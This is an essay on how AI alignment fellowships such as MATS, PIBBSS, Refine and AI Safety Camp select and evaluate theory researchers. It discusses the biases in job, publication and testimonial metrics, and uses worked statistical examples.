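Suppose that an experimental fellow and a conceptual fellow are equally able, and that each has a 5% chance of an offer from any employer who wants their kind of work. The experimenter can apply for 30 openings, but the theorist can apply for only 10. The chance of at least one offer from *n* openings is

*1 − 0.95ⁿ*

which is 79% for the experimenter and 40% for the theorist.

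Suppose that a program has 100 fellows like these, of whom 40 are theorists, and that the organisers divide each year's places between theorists and experimenters in proportion to the previous year's placements. In the first year, about 16 theorists and 47 experimenters find jobs, so the second intake has 25 theorists. The third has 15 and the fourth has 8. The number falls even though nobody on the selection committee has compared a theorist's work with an experimenter's and found it worse. The organisers may think they are being neutral, because they apply the same test to everyone.

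In practice the decline would probably slow, because the remaining theorists would have fewer rivals for the same ten openings. If each fellow's chances depended only on the number of openings per applicant, the program would settle at one theorist for every three experimenters, the same ratio as the openings. Either way, this year's hiring budgets would determine how many theorists the program trained, although those theorists might do their best work many years later.

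Organisers can avoid this by first deciding how many theorists they want, based on the research they think the field needs, and then comparing theorists only with one another. MATS already does part of this, since its choice of mentors largely fixes the number of places in each subject. But it would still have to avoid choosing fewer theory mentors just because their fellows were harder to place.

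### "Independent research"

In the 2024 survey by MATS, 29% of respondents were doing alignment research independently. That answer is hard to interpret. Demski, for example, could have truthfully chosen it that summer because he was continuing his research, but he was also unemployed. Discussions over the team's closure, and then applications for jobs and grants, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He set up a Patreon page for monthly payments from readers, and a commenter told him that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest tier then available to earn a salary.

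A theorist may also prefer to work independently. One commenter on MIRI's newsletter had drafted an open letter against the closure of MIRI's agent foundations team, but concluded after talking with the team that its members would be better off setting their own agendas and raising their own money than staying at an organisation with little hope for their work. AFFINE, an umbrella group, applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received relatively little. These researchers may have gained the freedom they needed and still been short of money.

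Using grants to measure the success of independent researchers would bring back much of the bias against theory that affects jobs, because funders have preferences too. Funders who spoke to yams and colleagues thought there were plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals on a few established research directions and fewer speculative new agendas. A theorist who wants to rethink what an agent is will find it harder to get funding than someone extending a mentor's existing agenda.

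The category of independent theorists can include both someone with two years of funding who turned down a job at an AI company and someone with six weeks of savings and twenty applications pending. To distinguish them, organisers could ask alumni whether they had looked for or refused a job, how long their money would last, and how much of the past month they had spent on research. They should also ask again a year later, since someone between jobs and someone with a settled independent career can give the same answers in any one month.

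### Papers

Papers may be a fairer measure than jobs in one respect, because nobody needs an employer to publish. Their main weakness is that good theory can take a very long time to be recognized. Christiano thinks his 2016 post about aligning AI built with roughly the machine-learning methods of that time describes AI in 2026 well. He is judging his own work, and he now thinks the post underrated scientific understanding. But if he is even roughly right, a count of his journal articles in 2018 would have missed the post, and a count of posts would have given it the same weight as any other.

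Results have the same problem. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete, so by his estimate even an excellent theorist there will probably not reach them. He thinks the work is worth doing because success would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI. A fellowship that judged theorists by whether their agendas succeeded would mostly measure how ambitious those agendas were.

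Some work also never becomes public. Demski wrote that his time at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out on highly secretive research. He planned to publish more on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and perhaps in academic papers. A jump in his published output after 2024 could therefore reflect greater openness rather than more discoveries.

AI has made the counts even harder to interpret. Resolution wrote in 2026 that the best models could now make nontrivial progress on theory, and it is building its organisation around that ability. But Resolution also argued in its launch announcement that models still lacked the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems are worth proving, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. A fellow who gives a model a clearly stated conjecture may now get back a proof and most of a paper without doing the work that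 distinguishes a good theorist.

Fellowships could check for that part of the work in an interview. A year or two after the program, an experienced theorist could read up to three pieces chosen by an alumnus, published or not, and then talk with the alumnus for an hour. The theorist could ask why they picked a particular definition, which alternatives failed, and what would happen to the main result without one of its assumptions. Someone with a single good definition would then have a fair chance against someone with nine papers. Interviews would take more work than counting papers, but there are so few theorists that a program could interview all of them.

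### What a job offer is still worth

The best argument for using jobs and papers is that anyone can check them. A theorist who says in a survey that they are still making progress may be right or may be fooling themselves, and an organiser has no quick way to tell which. An employer, meanwhile, has a strong reason to judge well. Teichman's interviewees told MATS that they had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they had to avoid hiring mistakes. They relied most on references from trusted colleagues who had worked directly with the candidate, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications.

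This kind of evidence is especially useful for conceptual researchers. Most people who discussed this with yams and colleagues thought the reliable way to recognise a strong connector was through long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. ARC hires in much this way. Most of its team first came as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks, and it sets significantly higher requirements for direct applicants for permanent posts. A permanent job there is therefore better evidence of theoretical ability than anything an outsider could learn from a profile.

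Employers can still turn down good people. Some interviewees in 2024 said that even a highly regarded connector might not suit an organisation whose leaders didn't share their ideas. In late 2025 some thought that three-month projects were often too short to show who could work without close supervision, so an offer made straight after a fellowship may be based on little evidence. References also help fellows more when employers already know their mentors, which may disadvantage someone whose mentor works alone on an unusual theory.

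These weaknesses affect rejections much more than offers. In the earlier example, an able fellow had a 5% chance at each opening. Suppose half the fellows of each kind are able, and the others have a 1% chance.

| | Experimenter, 30 openings | Theorist, 10 openings |
|---|---|---|
| Able fellow gets at least one offer | 79% | 40% |
| Less able fellow gets at least one offer | 26% | 10% |
| Chance that a fellow with an offer is able | 75% | 81% |
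| Chance that a fellow without an offer is able | 22% | 40% |

A job offer is good evidence of ability for both experimenters and theorists, and slightly better evidence for theorists. But the lack of an offer lowers the chance that an experimenter is capable from 50% to 22%, and lowers it for a theorist only to 40%. A study of theorists could therefore count a theory job as a success, but should record a theorist without one as unknown until someone has read their work.

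## Organisers' retrospectives of programs built for conceptual research

Several programs that looked for conceptual researchers have published their organisers' conclusions. These come closer than any survey or job record to describing how theorists did, because somebody has usually read each theorist's work by the end of a fellowship. The mentor knows which fellow has a promising definition but no theorem yet, and the organisers often know who got stuck halfway through. But the organisers had usually helped choose the fellows, and many wanted money or applicants for another round.

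### PIBBSS in 2022

The first PIBBSS fellowship lasted 12 weeks and had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, and most of the others from physics, neuroscience, biology or economics. Afterwards PIBBSS estimated that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 had made interesting progress on promising research, and that the program had made a significant difference to what 12 of them went on to do.

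PIBBSS arrived at 12 largely because many fellows had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand. That is a sensible way to look for a program's effect, but it favors newcomers. Someone who had already spent years on agent foundations could have done the summer's best work without being one of the 12. PIBBSS didn't publish how many people were in both groups, and the number could be as high as ten or as low as zero.

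In an appendix, the organisers sorted the projects by subject and grouped nine in agent foundations, complex systems or digital minds as work on the conceptual foundations of intelligent systems. Eleven fellows worked on these projects, roughly half of which gained research momentum. People who have seen the work rarely report a success rate for conceptual researchers as a group, as the organisers do here.

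Another five fellows tried to apply ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics to "prosaic" alignment, which deals with AI built by roughly today's methods. PIBBSS gave no success rate for them, but reported that their progress varied more, that their mentors were less excited afterwards, and that most of the projects that went well were by fellows who already knew some machine learning.

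PIBBSS attributed the difference to how much translation each project needed. A decision theorist who moves into agent foundations finds familiar questions and vocabulary, and mainly has to pick the questions that matter for alignment. An evolutionary biologist who wants to explain how a neural network learns must first decide what in the training process corresponds to an organism, or to selection. If PIBBSS is right, organisers who recruit from other disciplines should consider how far the proposed project is from the applicant's field, as well as the applicant's talent.

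The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from 14 projects and nobody assigned fellows to subjects at random. The people who chose agent foundations may simply have been stronger. But the evidence concerns how well a person suits a problem, which a table of later jobs can't show.

### Work that outsiders could not see

Few results from PIBBSS's 2022 program were public by the end of that year, which PIBBSS considered its main weakness. It suspected that academic incentives had led fellows to aim for papers when they could have shared their ideas sooner in forum posts.

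When a reader asked why the retrospective didn't link to the projects, the organisers replied that some teams were still working and wanted to wait, some had submitted manuscripts to academic venues, and some were checking whether publication could do harm. Other projects were meant mainly to inform the mentor's research and might never need a public result. A 2022 project on reinforcement learning as a model of how learning changes during development appeared at a cognitive science conference in 2024.

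Mentors can report on conceptual research long before anyone else can. After the 2023 program, Nora and Dusan heard from one mentor whose fellow had proved that a weak form of reflective stability is equivalent to dynamic consistency. Roughly, a reflectively stable agent would not choose to replace its own way of making decisions, and a dynamically consistent agent later carries out the plans it made earlier. Another mentor reported receiving pages of useful mathematical and philosophical ideas every week.

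Both comments give information about research quality that career records lack. The one about the theorem is better evidence because it identifies a specific result, whose proof another theorist could read and dispute. Organisers who want outsiders to trust their judgement could ask each mentor for one thing they learned from the fellow, stated precisely enough for someone else to check.

### The cohorts of 2023 and 2024

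PIBBSS took 18 fellows in 2023, who averaged about three more years of research experience than the 2022 fellows. The typical fellow was finishing a PhD or had recently finished one. The organisers, Nora and Dusan, were pleasantly surprised by the fellows' "lasting commitment" to work on AI risk, and believed that the program had changed the direction of more fellows than in 2022. They named several destinations, including other fellowships, AI safety organisations and university teaching, but didn't say how many fellows had stayed in the field. They published this in February 2024, five months after the program ended, but based it on an internal report from September, so "lasting" could mean a few months at most.

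PIBBSS had 12 fellows in 2024, one of them part-time. It wrote about six of them in detail and listed all 12 projects in an appendix. Six of the eight mentors who rated their project's outcome gave it at least 7 out of 10, and eight of nine thought they would probably want to mentor again. PIBBSS offered the full report to funders only, so other readers can't tell whether the two lower ratings went to theorists.

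One mentor called a fellow's result "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks). This rating is more informative than a 7 out of 10 because it compares the work with papers that other people can read. The claim is also modest, which makes it easier to believe.

PIBBSS has published less about the cohorts since then. At the end of May 2026, LessWrong's *PIBBSS* page listed retrospectives for the first three programs but none for 2025. The 2026 program ran in London over the summer, and the first winter cohort will be in Cape Town until February 2027.

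When advertising the winter program, PIBBSS wrote that more than 73 alumni had "gone on to roles in government, AI safety labs, academia, and independent research". The first three cohorts had 50 members, so 73 is probably close to the total number of alumni up to 2025. Many fellows were academics before they came. A neuroscientist who spent a summer at PIBBSS, decided not to pursue alignment and returned to the same laboratory would still count as having gone on to a role in academia.

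### Did the senior fellows do better?

In 2022, PIBBSS noticed that fellows with little research experience tended to struggle. It planned to take fewer applicants without graduate-level experience, though it didn't consider this a large change of mind and still thought some junior people were worth admitting. The next two cohorts were each more senior than the last, and in 2024 PIBBSS credited seniority with more sophisticated and complete research. But it had also changed much of the program over the same period.

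| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Research experience | Mostly graduate level | About three years more on average | Higher again |
| Place of work | Fellow's choice, with an optional office in Prague | Remote, then six weeks together in Prague | Three months together in London |
| Reporting | Weekly check-ins | Three project reports and a symposium | Structured reports and a symposium |
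| Projects | More than half on conceptual foundations or ethics | Wide mix | More work on current AI systems |

Nora and Dusan thought that the project reports, their own greater attention to output, and the six weeks in Prague had all helped fellows produce more in 2023. In 2024 PIBBSS hired a program director for the fellowship, who organised extra events that some fellows valued highly.

The applicants probably changed in other ways too. Dušan Nešić (the Dusan of the 2023 retrospective) commented on Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024) that PIBBSS had raised its bar as it became more popular, so the same number of people had passed the first stage for two years. Later fellows may therefore have been better for reasons unrelated to their years of experience.

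Suppose seniority makes no difference, but living together raises every fellow's chance of doing good work from 40% to 60%. A program takes 20 fellows a year. Five are senior in the first year and 15 in the second, when the program also starts housing fellows together. The organisers would see eight successes and then 12, and could easily attribute the increase to the ten additional senior fellows. They would find the mistake by comparing seniors with juniors within each year, because both groups would succeed at the same rate. Two of the five seniors and six of the 15 juniors would succeed in the first year, and nine of the 15 seniors and three of the five juniors in the second.

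The change in subject matter could also explain why the work in 2024 looked more complete. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and co-wrote the 2023 retrospective, commented on Kidd's post that she hadn't been entirely happy with the program's research output in its first two years. She had seen many intriguing theoretical ideas lead to nothing productive because they lacked contact with experiments, so she wanted roughly 10 to 15% of each cohort to do empirical machine learning. Experiments usually lead to finished papers sooner than theory does, so a program that admits both more senior people and more experimenters will probably get more papers even if seniority doesn't help theorists.

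Ammann's comment also gives context for the 2023 retrospective, in which she and Nešić were "considerably more excited" about the fellows' research than they had been the year before. Someone can think a second cohort did better than the first and still be disappointed with both. Most retrospectives compare a program with its own past, so readers learn more about whether the organisers think it is improving than about how good it is.

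The mentors who rated projects 7 out of 10 or more had also selected the fellows who did them. Lucas Teixeira, then PIBBSS's research director, wrote in the same discussion that a committee screened applicants to the fellowship but mentors made the final decisions. Even if the ratings were completely honest, a mentor who is too impressed by applicants who talk fluently about agency will carry that bias into both the selection and the rating, and the rating will then seem to confirm that the choice was good.

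The best evidence for preferring senior people is still the observation from 2022, because all the fellows that year were in the same program. PIBBSS didn't publish numbers for it, and thought the less experienced fellows would have benefited from more structure. It then added a lot of structure, with reports on each fellow's goal, plan and progress, but admitted fewer people with little experience. So PIBBSS never really tested whether less experienced theorists would do well in the more structured program.

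PIBBSS could still use its files to test whether research experience predicts the quality of fellows' reports. It presumably has the CVs of everyone it admitted, and it has the final project reports from 2023 on. Theorists who had no part in selection could rate one cohort's reports without seeing the names, and PIBBSS could then compare the ratings with each fellow's years of research experience. Fellows in one cohort had the same residency and reporting rules, so those couldn't explain the result. Years of experience may matter less than whether someone has worked on a similar problem before, as PIBBSS's account of prosaic alignment suggests.

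### Refine and the search for new agendas

Refine had a very demanding target for how many fellows should succeed, while PIBBSS never set one. Conjecture, an AI safety company, hosted Refine, an incubator for conceptual researchers, from August to October 2022 with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Adam Shimi, who ran it, thought the field had too few approaches and that the limited mentoring available kept newcomers to existing ones. He wanted people who would develop radically different agendas of their own, as Wentworth, Christiano, Kosoy and Hubinger had done. Participants therefore got feedback on their ideas but, unlike fellows at MATS, had no individual mentors.

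In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi described what all five participants were doing a few weeks after the program. Two had their own research plans, though both were fairly close to established approaches. One was still developing a plan, one had found a neglected opportunity in building up the field, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. He scored this as 0 out of 5, though other criteria could have given the same outcomes different scores.

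| Definition of success | Participants |
|---|---|
| Has a radically different agenda | 0 of 5 |
| Is pursuing their own research plan | 2 of 5 |
| Is pursuing or still developing one | 3 of 5 |
| Is doing that or building up the field | 4 of 5 |
| Would highly recommend the program | 5 of 5 |

All five also said that Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done, and together they published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. Shimi expected most or all of them to make relevant contributions eventually. He could report a failure because he had committed to a specific result, whereas "interesting progress" is so broad that almost any organiser could find some.

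That none of Refine's five participants produced a new agenda is not strong evidence that Refine chose badly. Very few people in the field have founded an agenda, and three months is little time to do it. Even if each participant had a one-in-five chance, a group of five would produce no new agenda about a third of the time.

Shimi nevertheless thought that a program like Refine should select strongly for people who want to work on conceptual alignment immediately, can cope with the emotional and financial strain of independent research, can generate their own ideas, and can make mistakes and learn from them. Most participants did well on these traits overall, but each needed to improve on at least one. This resembles the view of the MATS mentor who multiplies philosophical skill by mathematical skill, since in both cases one weakness can outweigh several strengths.

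Refine can't show whether these are the right traits, because it had no participant who reached the goal to compare with the others. The list is an experienced researcher's hypothesis about what went wrong. Some of the traits would be easy to test during selection. An organiser could send applicants a serious objection to their writing sample and see how they respond after a week. Their tolerance for a year of uncertain income is much harder to assess from a form.

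Shimi also blamed the applicant pool, which limits whom a program can admit, however well it selects. He had advertised on websites and in chat groups used by people already interested in effective altruism or rationality, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and he had no realistic chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. PIBBSS recruited from a much wider range of disciplines but still had trouble attracting legal and political theorists.

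Shimi decided not to run another cohort, partly because he had come to doubt the goal of producing new researchers, which he thought left the next generation to work out what would solve alignment. In the comments, a reader asked whether there were statistics on earlier MATS cohorts or other programs for conceptual researchers. Shimi knew of none but guessed that MATS might have some.

### An outside count at AI Safety Camp

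Unlike most programs, AI Safety Camp, which forms project teams that work for a few weeks, commissioned an outside evaluation. The program is only partly for theorists. One later edition had 130 participants on 26 projects, ranging from agent foundations to copyright litigation. The evaluation is useful here because the evaluators started from a list of participants and looked up what they had gone on to do.

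Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin studied 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps for Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. Sixty-seven had written something related to AI, counting posts on LessWrong. Twenty-one had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp but at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project or anything that followed from it. Holton and Yagudin then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, leaving eight who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

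Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 of the 249 (about 10%) replied. Four said that the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. They make up 16.7% of respondents, but only 1.6% of all participants if the camp wasn't pivotal for anyone else. Holton and Yagudin trusted the figure from the participant list most (eight out of 101, or 7.9%) and estimated that the camp turned 5 to 10% of participants into researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

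By excluding people with earlier research experience, Holton and Yagudin avoided crediting the camp with careers that had already begun. Their method answers the question of what effect the program had, but it would mislead anyone who used it for selection. An organiser who studied the remaining eight to decide whom to admit might see that none had earlier research experience and conclude that it doesn't matter.

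The count may also miss some theorists. Someone who had published on decision theory before the camp could fall outside the eight even if the camp introduced them to alignment. Someone who wrote only on LessWrong would apparently count among the 67 people with written work, but not among those with a publication. Arb Research did not try to assess research quality, which it considered too difficult.

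The most unusual result is that Arb found no AI-related writing by 34 of the 101 participants, which a collection of success stories would not reveal. Some of the 34 may have lost interest, and others may have run out of money or taken AI safety jobs that don't involve writing. Arb didn't investigate, but suggested that someone should find out why participants had not moved into the field.

Even this evaluation wasn't fully independent. Holton and Yagudin disclosed that Arb's two directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp, and that both they and the camp's organisers could comment on the report before it came out. Holton investigated independently. The report also cites Leech as an example of a typical researcher the camp had produced. In such a small field, a program may find it hard to hire an evaluator who understands the work and has no connection to the people involved.

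### Programs that select for different things

A few smaller programs focus on theory more closely than AI Safety Camp does, and their organisers look for quite different people. The organiser of Dovetail, a fellowship in agent foundations, turned down some applicants because their interests were too far from the organiser's own or their mathematics was too weak, and others because they were too advanced, in their careers or in mathematics, for the organiser to help. The organiser reported that the main visible outcomes were posts on LessWrong and a website.

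Rejecting applicants for being too strong makes sense if the purpose is to help them, but it makes later outcomes hard to interpret. If the applicants Dovetail turned away went on to do better work than its fellows, that could be because the organiser correctly judged that the strongest of them needed no help. Dovetail's fellows also come from the middle of the range in mathematical skill, so there is range restriction at both ends.

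Dovetail's applicants also fell into two fairly distinct groups. Some already shared the outlook of the agent foundations community, and others seemed to be applying to anything related to AI. An organiser who knows this can save time, but should be careful not to treat familiarity with the community as a sign of ability. Refine had recruited almost entirely from people familiar with the community, which Shimi thought was part of the reason it found no radically new agendas.

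AFFINE, the group that had sought funding for former MIRI researchers, held a month-long seminar on alignment theory for 30 people in 2026. Its organisers avoided judging participants by their output because they thought pressure for quick results leads newcomers to choose easier, less important problems. Participants didn't believe them at first and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers solved this by telling everyone plainly that the seminar was for ambitious theory and that nobody expected significant progress within a month.

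The organisers had little to measure after that. A month later, participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of 10 for whether they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem. AFFINE was proud of these scores but told readers that the numbers didn't matter. Pivotal, a research fellowship that also covers policy, also averaged 9.1 for recommendations from its fellows, and warned that such scores are easy to game and aren't the same as research impact. Since two such different programs got the same recommendation score, it is little help in deciding which of them finds better theorists.

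Several AFFINE participants wanted to work in governance or public communication and did not intend to become researchers. The organisers first saw this as a flaw in a theory seminar, but later decided that these people had benefited a great deal and that they would admit some on purpose next time. If someone later counted how many alumni were doing theory, these participants would all count as losses unless the organisers had recorded what each person wanted at the start.

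Iliad also runs training in alignment theory. Its *Announcement* of its 2026 programs describes them as successors to a pilot residency it ran with PIBBSS. Iliad selects participants for its taught course by yet another criterion, technical excellence in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. Strong performance in the course can lead to a mentored fellowship run with PrincInt, so the organisers can watch people work before offering them a longer place. If they kept the course results of all participants, including those who didn't go on to the fellowship, they could later check how well those results predicted research.

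Refine's preference for unorthodox thinkers and Iliad's for technical excellence could lead them to choose very different people from the same applicants. Nobody can yet say which preference works better, because the programs differ in length, teaching and purpose as well as in whom they admit, and they follow up their participants differently.

### Highlights, founders and testimonials

Organisers who want to show what their program has achieved naturally write about the alumni who did well. In its funding request on the website Manifund, PIBBSS told donors that its alumni had started their own organisations, and gave Simplex as the example. Adam Shai founded Simplex to apply computational mechanics, a theory of how systems predict their own future, to neural networks. He had a PhD and more than a decade of research experience on the neural basis of intelligent behavior.

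Shai came to PIBBSS as an affiliate, a role that lasts longer than a fellowship. Nešić explained that PIBBSS chose affiliates mainly for a proven record of excellent research, often after a personal recommendation. Simplex's success therefore supports that way of choosing people, but offers little guidance on choosing fellows from applications. A donor who saw only the word "alumni" could easily miss the difference between affiliates and fellows.

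Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000 and said he had been impressed by Shai's project, Martín Soto's on decision theory and Gabriel Weil's on tort law. PIBBSS had featured all three in its publicity. Kidd said he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and preferred to rely on experts such as those at PIBBSS. He also wasn't sure that PIBBSS's selection process was as good as it could be, and urged PIBBSS to publish it and ask for criticism. Clem von Stengel, who had led the 2024 fellowship, agreed that this was important and that PIBBSS didn't do it very well.

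Leech, who had volunteered on PIBBSS's admissions team, commented on the funding page that when he met someone impressive in AI safety, they had often come in through PIBBSS. This counts in the program's favor, but it has survivorship bias, since Leech was unlikely to meet alumni who had left the field. An organiser choosing fellows needs to know what share of everyone PIBBSS admitted became impressive.

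More than one program can also claim the same success. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. In the comments on AI Safety Camp's *Funding case*, a researcher at Apollo credited the camp with getting them into the field, and AI Safety Camp counts two of Apollo's founders among its alumni. Timaeus also appears in MATS's survey, and PIBBSS told donors that one of its advisers had recruited the mathematician behind the research direction that Timaeus pursues. These claims may all be true, since a founder can need several kinds of help. But adding up the successes each program reports will count some of them twice, and may miss people who attended three programs and then left the field.

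Highlights can also make a common trait look like a cause of success. Suppose a cohort has 15 fellows with PhDs and five without, and 40% of each group do well. The organisers write about all eight successful fellows, six of whom have PhDs. A reader who sees that three quarters of the successful fellows had doctorates may decide to favor applicants who have one, although it made no difference. The reader would need to know that three quarters of the whole cohort had doctorates too.

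### What the full list adds

PIBBSS helpfully published complete lists of its 2023 and 2024 projects, so readers can check how well the highlights represent the other fellows. Going by the project descriptions, at least nine of the 18 fellows in 2023 worked mainly by argument, definition or proof. Their subjects included abstraction, self-modifying agents, and a mathematical model of deception. Readers can identify only one of the nine, Soto, from the highlights of that year's retrospective, which mention him twice, once for his results and once in a quotation from his mentor.

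The list also includes a fellow who planned to distinguish honest from manipulative communication by AI systems and to explore what it would mean for a user to trust such a system. PIBBSS noted that the fellow had submitted no written work but didn't say why. The reason could have been, for example, illness, a new job or an idea that needed more time. Researchers could still include this fellow in a follow-up study. If PIBBSS had published only highlights, nobody outside the program would have known about the project.

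The 2024 list shows why it is too early to treat the remaining fellows as failures. Mateusz Bagiński spent that summer investigating the basic concepts people use to think about minds, agency and alignment, and was not among the six fellows PIBBSS highlighted. In 2026 AFFINE named him as a mentor at its theory seminar. An analyst who used the highlights to predict who would still be doing conceptual work two years later would have misclassified him.

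PIBBSS's lists give names but not outcomes, so someone still has to find out what each person did next. PIBBSS could make the lists useful for selection by adding each fellow's background at the time of application and their later work. It would also need to record how each person got in, so that readers don't confuse affiliates chosen for past work with fellows chosen from applications.

Publishing such a table would cause problems for small programs. Removing the names wouldn't help much, because readers could still recognise the only law professor in a group of 18. Few fellows would want strangers to read that their project had produced nothing, and organisers might start choosing safer projects to avoid reporting failures. PIBBSS could instead give the table to an outside researcher who agreed to publish only combined results for several cohorts. In 2022 it said it was open to discussing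 a more detailed evaluation with a project evaluator, with some limits on what could be shared.

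## Application records linked to later results

*MATS fellow selection* (10 May 2026) links MATS applications to mentors' ratings and alumni publications for cohorts 6.0 to 10.0. No other alignment fellowship appears to have published anything comparable.

MATS staff, or people working closely with them, almost certainly produced the analysis, which is on a public website but has no named author. It uses test scores and ratings that only MATS would have. Someone called Sanyu re-scored old applications for one part, *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, and a Sanyu on MATS's staff runs the application process. MATS doesn't mention it where it introduces its staff, explains its application process or advises applicants, so the analysis is best treated as a working document that happens to be public.

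An AI probably did much of the work. A method note in MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* refers to "CLAUDE.md", a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. The commentary also sometimes contradicts the tables. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the commentary says the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree grew, but the table shows it falling from 44% to 35%. The tables are more likely to be right, because code calculated them from the records. Even so, whoever ran the analysis had to fix a bug that would have silently emptied several important columns.

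### What a mentor's rating measures

Mentors score each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and alignment with MATS's mission, and the analysis averages the four scores. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* looks for the single weighted combination of the scores that captures as much of the variation among fellows as possible. This combination would capture about 25% of the variation if the scores were unrelated and 100% if they always moved together. It captured between 60% and 69% in cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, with nearly equal weights on all four scores. The average correlation between pairs of scores must therefore be roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

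MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a fellow influences every score. Another possible explanation is that good fellows tend to be good at several things. To find out, MATS could ask two people who know a fellow's work to rate it separately. If one person's domain skill score predicted the other's domain skill score better than the other's mission alignment score, that would suggest the categories measure different qualities. Separate scores matter for theorists because a fellow who finds excellent definitions but rarely finishes anything could get the same average as someone who is fairly good at everything.

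Ratings also depend on what mentors want. In the thread *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, Kidd told the critic who thought MATS participants were getting worse that mentor ratings were among the measures that had "consistently increased". The critic suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted little besides machine-learning skill. Kidd agreed that more mentors cared mainly about research execution, and thought this was good.

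The ratings don't show a steady rise. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives averages of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 for cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, and only the first three had finished when Kidd wrote. Kidd may have been thinking of earlier cohorts. MATS describes the ratings as remarkably stable, but the increase in 9.0 is larger than chance would usually produce, and the share of fellows rated 8 or higher rose from 25% to 40%. The fellows in that cohort could have been better, or their mentors could have rated more generously. MATS could check by comparing the same mentors' ratings from different years.

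Fellows also write a research plan midway through the program, and reviewers score it. If reviewers and mentors were both good at recognising the same quality, their scores should agree. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (SRP and FRP are its abbreviations for the plan) reports correlations between the two sets of scores of 0.23 in cohort 7.0, 0.11 in 8.0 and 0.06 in 9.0. Plan scores were also almost uncorrelated with whether fellows later published (0.08, −0.03 and 0.04). The 9.0 figure means little because hardly anyone in that cohort had published yet, but fellows in 7.0 had had more than a year to publish.

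Mentors answered more concrete questions after the winter 2023–24 program. According to MATS, they thought 77% of the fellows they evaluated could produce a top conference paper within a year, 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team, and 16% could found a new organisation. Enough time has passed for MATS to check these predictions. A theory mentor could instead be asked to predict, for example, whether another researcher will be using the fellow's definition in three years.

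*MATS fellow selection* doesn't compare mentors' ratings with later publications in its main findings, although MATS has both for many of the same people.

### The coding test

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares how well scores on CodeSignal, a standardised coding test, predicted admission with how well they predicted mentors' ratings. For admission, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant who got in scored higher than a randomly chosen applicant who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

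| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with a score and a rating | Correlation with rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

Applicants with high scores on the coding test were clearly more likely to get in, but those who became fellows didn't get better ratings than other fellows. MATS calls this a robust finding, and the overview recommends that the autumn 2026 program drop the test or give it less weight. MATS still tests applicants' coding. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, it gave applicants to its Empirical track one or two standardised assessments, and the coding assessment takes three to five hours.

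Each correlation is imprecise because it comes from at most 71 people. Together, the three cohorts give a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.23 to +0.05. A strong positive link between CodeSignal scores and ratings is therefore very unlikely among fellows. But MATS uses the test on applicants, and the link could be stronger among them.

### How selection can hide a real link

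One reason is range restriction. The people selected have more similar test scores than the full applicant pool, which weakens the correlation between scores and performance even though the test is as good as before. If a test has a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants, it accounts for 25% of the variation in performance, and everything else accounts for 75%. If selection cuts the standard deviation of scores to 40% of its original value, the test's contribution falls to 16% of its former size, from 25 to 4, while the other 75 stays the same. The test then accounts for 4 parts in 79, or about 5%, and the correlation is about 0.22.

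The selection records for cohort 10.0 show something similar. MATS used a composite score to decide which applicants reached the final stage, where mentors ranked them. In MATS's analysis, the composite's AUC for predicting whether an applicant would be ranked was 0.82 among all Empirical track applicants, but 0.68 among those who reached the final stage. The first figure is inflated because mentors couldn't rank applicants the composite had already excluded, while the second leaves out most of the weak applicants the composite was meant to identify.

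Selection can also hide a link when strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Suppose equal numbers of applicants fall into the four groups below. Good coding adds 1 point to a mentor's rating and good research judgement adds 2. The program admits everyone with at least one of these strengths.

| Coding | Research judgement | Rating | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 8 | Yes |
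| Strong | Weak | 6 | Yes |
| Weak | Strong | 7 | Yes |
| Weak | Weak | 5 | No |

Strong coders would average a rating of 7 and weak coders 6 among all applicants, but both groups average 7 among those admitted. The weak coders got in only because they had good research judgement, which makes up for their coding. An analyst who looked only at fellows would conclude that coding doesn't matter, even though being a strong coder adds a point to a person's rating.

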